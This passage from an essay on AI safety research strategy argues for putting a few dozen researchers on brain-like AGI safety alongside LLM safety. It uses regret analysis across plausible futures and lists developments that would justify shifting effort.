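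But a field that concentrates on the most likely design can still fail to make that design safe. Arb Research's summary of the reasoning behind iterative alignment lists about a dozen assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. If there were 12 independent assumptions, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them were true would be only 28%. The real assumptions overlap, and iterative alignment could work even if some are false, so its chances should be better than that. Its reliance on so many assumptions is still a reason to fund several different approaches to LLM safety before counting that 95% as covered.

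Concentrating on one possibility makes the most sense for individuals. A researcher gets better at one problem by staying with it, and doesn't need to hedge if other people are working on the alternatives. Ord makes a related point in *Broad Timelines*. He thinks uncertainty over when AI will transform the world should affect how one person contributes, but matters even more for the portfolio of work that people do together.

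### Planning without trusted probabilities

Planners who don't trust their probabilities can use robust decision making, an approach developed largely at the RAND Corporation. They test each plan against many plausible futures and look for a plan that does acceptably in all of them, even if it isn't the best in any. One way is to measure regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

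The table shows the regret under the model, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing the same workforce. It assumes that each doubling of the effort on a problem raises the chance of solving it by ten percentage points.

| If the truth is | 1% on brain-like AGI | 10% on brain-like AGI | 25% on brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI 5% likely, nothing carries over | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
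| Brain-like AGI 5% likely, 30% carries over | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Brain-like AGI 60% likely, nothing carries over | 30 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Brain-like AGI 60% likely, 30% carries over | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The first plan is close to the current division. It works very well if brain-like AGI is unlikely, but it could fall 30 percentage points short of the best plan if Byrnes is right about both the probability and the carry-over. Putting a quarter of the workforce on brain-like AGI never falls more than four points short, so someone who wanted to limit the worst regret would choose that.

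This result depends mostly on the third row. A planner who thought a 60% chance of brain-like AGI was absurd would delete the last two rows, and the current division would then have the smallest worst-case regret. So robust decision making reduces the need for exact probabilities, but people still have to decide which probabilities to take seriously.

It is reasonable to keep the third row, since Byrnes has studied the subject for years and holds roughly that view, but to give it less weight than the others, because LLMs are so far ahead. I would aim for a few dozen people working on brain-like AGI, with enough experience between them to train others. That is far more than today, but it would take only about 5% of the people working on LLM safety, and the team could expand if the outlook changed.

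### Signs that should change the plan

Planners should write down beforehand which developments would make them move people to expand a team. Each development will be easy to explain away as it comes, so without written criteria they might never expand the team. Outsiders could see all of the following signs, or at least learn of them by asking the developers.

- **A safety method for LLMs works, or fails, on a small agent that learned only from rewards.** Researchers can run this experiment now. If several methods work, fewer people need to prepare separately for brain-like AGI. If they mostly fail, more should.
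- **A system that never imitated human text learns unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as a person.** Planners should expand work on brain-like AGI at once, including by moving people from LLM safety, and should not wait for the system to become useful.
- **LLM developers start to get most of a model's abilities from reinforcement learning.** Researchers should move from human feedback towards reward functions. This is worth doing whether or not anyone expects brain-like AGI.
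- **Engineers build a better learning system from a newly published account of the cortex.** Copying the brain becomes the likelier route. People should talk to the laboratories involved about what they publish next, and put more effort into rewards that any builder could use.
- **Neuroscientists work out how a human social drive operates.** Funders should pay engineers to write it as a reward function and test it in simple agents, so that it is ready for builders on either route.
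- **An LLM-based system runs a large project for years without human help.** This would remove one of Byrnes's main reasons to expect a different design. Funders should put more into LLM safety and stop starting brain research that would take decades to help.
- **LLMs stop improving for two years although developers keep spending more on them.** Other designs become more likely and there is more time to prepare for them, so slow research on human drives becomes a better investment.
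- **AI systems do open-ended safety research that independent experts find correct.** People can leave more of the design-specific work for AI to do later, and should spend more of their own time checking it.
- **The number of people on brain-like AGI safety reaches a few dozen.** The next person would then add much less than the fourth one did, and funders should work out the comparison again before hiring more.
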